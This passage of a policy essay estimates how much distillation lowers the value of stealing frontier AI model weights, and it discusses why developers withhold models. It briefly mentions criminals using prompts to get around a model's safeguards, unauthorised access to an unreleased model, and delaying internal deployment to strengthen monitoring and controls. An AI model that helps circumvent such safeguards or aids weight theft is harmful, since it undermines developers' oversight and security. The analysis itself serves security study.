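Here $r$ is a share of months, while the experiments measured shares of test scores. Those ranged from 0.1 to 0.65, with the lower half more plausible for the skills that matter. The estimates for Kimi K3 give a rough figure in months. K3 was about six months behind at launch, and distillation had perhaps saved Moonshot a month or two, so without it K3 would have been seven or eight months behind. That makes $r$ between 1/7 and 2/8, or about 0.14 to 0.25. If distillation saved four months, $r$ was 4/10, or 0.4. But these savings came from several years of American models, and a single new model might save a rival less time.

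The gap in months between the leaders and their rivals gives a reasonable value for $L$. A stolen model doesn't improve, so a rival that stays six months behind the leaders will match today's released models in about six months. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months for hacking is therefore a rough estimate of $L$ for a released model, as is the five months it took before anyone could download a model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

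$L$ is longer for an unreleased model because those gaps are measured between release dates. The essay *Model access for third parties* guesses that public models will probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months. Adding that lag to six months gives an $L$ of 9 to 12 months, counted from the day the developer finishes the model.

$L$ is also meant to describe a rival working alone, but nobody has observed one. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive report from an American think tank, says that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by distillation. Their pace so far includes those gains, so their unaided pace must be a little slower.

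Losing access to chips could slow them much more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. That would raise $L$ and make stolen weights worth more, whether or not the model had been released.

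Less evidence is available for $d$. A company can start collecting answers on the day of release, as MiniMax showed, but training takes longer, and Lambert thought K3's five weeks were too short. Two months is a guess at how long a well-prepared company would need.

These values give a premium of 7% in the low case ($L = 6$, $r = 0.14$), 18% in the middle case ($L = 9$, $r = 0.25$) and 38% in the high case ($L = 12$, $r = 0.4$). The middle figure drops to 8% if distillers need four months and rises to 25% if they need only one.

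Suppose, in the middle case, that the developer releases the model three months after finishing it and $G$ is also nine months. A theft on the day the developer finishes is then worth 38.5 lead-months, and a theft on release day is worth 16. Stealing the model three months earlier makes the theft worth 2.4 times as much, compared with 1.18 times for a model that nobody will ever be able to distil.

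The premium also depends on the shape of the curve, and the assumption that the gap closes evenly is doubtful. SCSP's chart of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the American lead over China shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The chart measures the lead against a moving frontier, but a rival that releases a major model every six months may well approach a fixed target in jumps too. In the extreme case, the gap stays at $G$ until month $L$ and then vanishes, and the exponent of 2 disappears from the formula for the premium.

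The other doubtful assumption is that distillation brings a rival closer without helping it catch up sooner. A rival with that head start would more likely keep working at its usual speed and catch up earlier. This is equivalent to replacing $r$ with $1-(1-r)^2$, so an $r$ of 0.25 has the same effect as one of about 0.44.

| Assumption | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes evenly | 7% | 18% | 38% |
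| Gap closes in one jump | 11% | 24% | 50% |
| Rival keeps its own pace after distilling | 13% | 36% | 80% |

The choice of curve affects the estimate about as much as the uncertainty about $r$ does. A premium of a fifth to a third seems the most defensible guess. A premium near zero, or one that nearly doubles the weights' value, would require unusual assumptions.

### What the calculation leaves out

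**Research that speeds itself up.** Lead-months count every month of gap equally. That is a poor assumption if AI does much of the work of building better AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly this summer, mainly because models are increasingly good at building their successors. *Model access for third parties* reproduces forecasts from the AI Futures Project of how many times faster software research would go with the best internal model, and adds its own estimates for older ones:

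| Date in the forecast | Best model | Model 3 months old | Model 6 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts sharply, so the dates are outdated. According to the essay, the numbers probably overstate the disadvantage for most outsiders, who don't spend their time on software research. Rival AI developers do, and being six months behind reduces their research speed by a little under half in the first row and by 96% in the second. If anything like this happens, closing the same six-month gap becomes far more valuable, and the 2.4 times figure understates the importance of having the weights early.

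The effect on the distillation premium is less obvious. Research gains build on one another, so the first months of possession count for more than later ones. Distillation can't help rivals during those first months, so this shrinks the premium. But release also lets rivals rent the model for research without first training a distilled copy. If renting closed a tenth of the gap from day one, that alone would create a premium of 11%, nearly as much as distillation does at $L = 6$ and $r = 0.3$.

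Developers can limit renting too. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 gives deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

**Filtered skills.** The same article describes Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as identical, except that Fable 5 gives those worse answers and does not answer questions about security, biology, chemistry and distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the announcement, which describes the filters as separate AI systems, so a thief who took the public product's weights would presumably have the restricted model. In the filtered subjects, $r$ is about zero even though the model is on sale, so release barely lowers the value of the weights.

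**Leaks from unreleased models.** If an unreleased model passes on a share $u$ through its smaller siblings or a careless partner, the premium shrinks. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{1 - u\left(1-d/L\right)^2}{1 - r\left(1-d/L\right)^2}$$

In the middle case, a $u$ of 0.1 cuts the premium from 18% to 11%. The few unauthorised users of Mythos Preview would hardly raise $u$, even though they had used it regularly for two weeks according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). A competent distiller with the same access might raise it noticeably.

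**Other developers.** If only one developer keeps its model in-house, rivals can still distil models sold by others, such as OpenAI or Google. They lose only the difference between distilling the withheld model and distilling the next best one, which is probably much less than $r$. The premium in the table fits better if all the leading developers withhold their models at once.

**Thieves who could never distil.** A criminal gang has too little computing power to train a student model, so for the gang $r$ is zero and an unreleased model carries no premium. Release does let the gang rent the model and try to use prompts to get around its safeguards.

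For criminals, $L$ should be the time until somebody publishes weights of equal ability, since downloading a file is easier than stealing one. For hacking, AISI's figure is 4 to 7 months. Open models are also cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Criminals also benefit indirectly from distillation, because a Chinese company that distils an American model and publishes the resulting weights shortens this time.

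### Withholding a model

Distillation gives developers a reason to keep models in-house, but none seems to have publicly given it as their reason. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview only for safety, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026). Sceptics suspected that it was short of computing power. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. *Release tension* lists protection from distillation among the benefits of keeping a model private, but this is The Economist's analysis, not a statement by either company.

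The August risk report on Anthropic's "Model 2" gives no reason involving rivals for not releasing it either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we do not currently have plans to release this model externally". Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too likely to "accelerate others". The last guess is the closest to a concern about distillation, but it would also apply to a rival that only rented the model.

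The commercial motive for keeping a model internal probably grows with time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that the advantage of doing so increases as the model gets better at technical work, because a company that alone has an AI able to speed up research has a strong reason to guard it. Such a company might prefer to talk about safety, and both motives could be sincere.

Anthropic's latest decision, to pause the general release of new frontier models, is a useful test because the company had complained about distillation all year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei listed the pause among the steps Anthropic had already taken towards his principles for AI legislation. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's reason, that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard"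 that more capable models require. The passage doesn't mention distillation.

The classifiers that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 covered distillation as well as hacking and biology, so better "misuse classifiers" might include better distillation filters. But that suggests Anthropic's answer to distillation is filtering, and that withholding models is a stopgap until the filters improve. Anthropic did sell Fable 5 to the public within four months of accusing three Chinese companies of distilling Claude.

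With the original figures ($G = L = 6$, $d = 2$, $r = 0.3$), each rival that distils a released model gains 2.4 lead-months. Anthropic and the American agencies have between them accused six Chinese developers of distillation. If all six gained that much, their gains would total 14.4 lead-months, and one of them that also stole the weights would gain another 15.6. If the developer withholds the model, whatever its motive, nobody gains anything unless a theft succeeds, in which case the thief gains 18 lead-months.

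On these numbers, less leaks if a model is withheld than if it is released, at any given risk of theft. Withholding would leak more only if it raised the chance of theft from low to above 80%, which is hard to believe even though a model that rivals cannot query is a more tempting target. Withholding helps less if rivals can distil a model nearly as good from another company.

But adding up lead-months treats six companies that each get slightly closer as equivalent to one that gets everything, though these are very different events. A government that steals the weights has reason to keep the theft quiet. A developer that withholds a model trades a steady, fairly predictable loss from distillation for a rare loss from theft that could be very large, and it can't estimate the odds of that theft from usage logs.

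The pause also lengthens the time in which distillation cannot substitute for theft. In the middle case, with $G = 9$, postponing release from month three to month six raises the value of a theft in month three from 16 lead-months to nearly 18, so a delay modestly benefits a thief who needs a few months to get in.

Anthropic seems to be treating its model weights as needing more protection. Separately from the release pause, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as wanting the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment".

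Embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, so more outsiders can see an unreleased model's answers, though not its weights. Anthropic also held back full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei presented that as a safety measure, but limiting internal use may also have left fewer copies to steal. It also means the company gets less of the research help that makes an unreleased model worth having.
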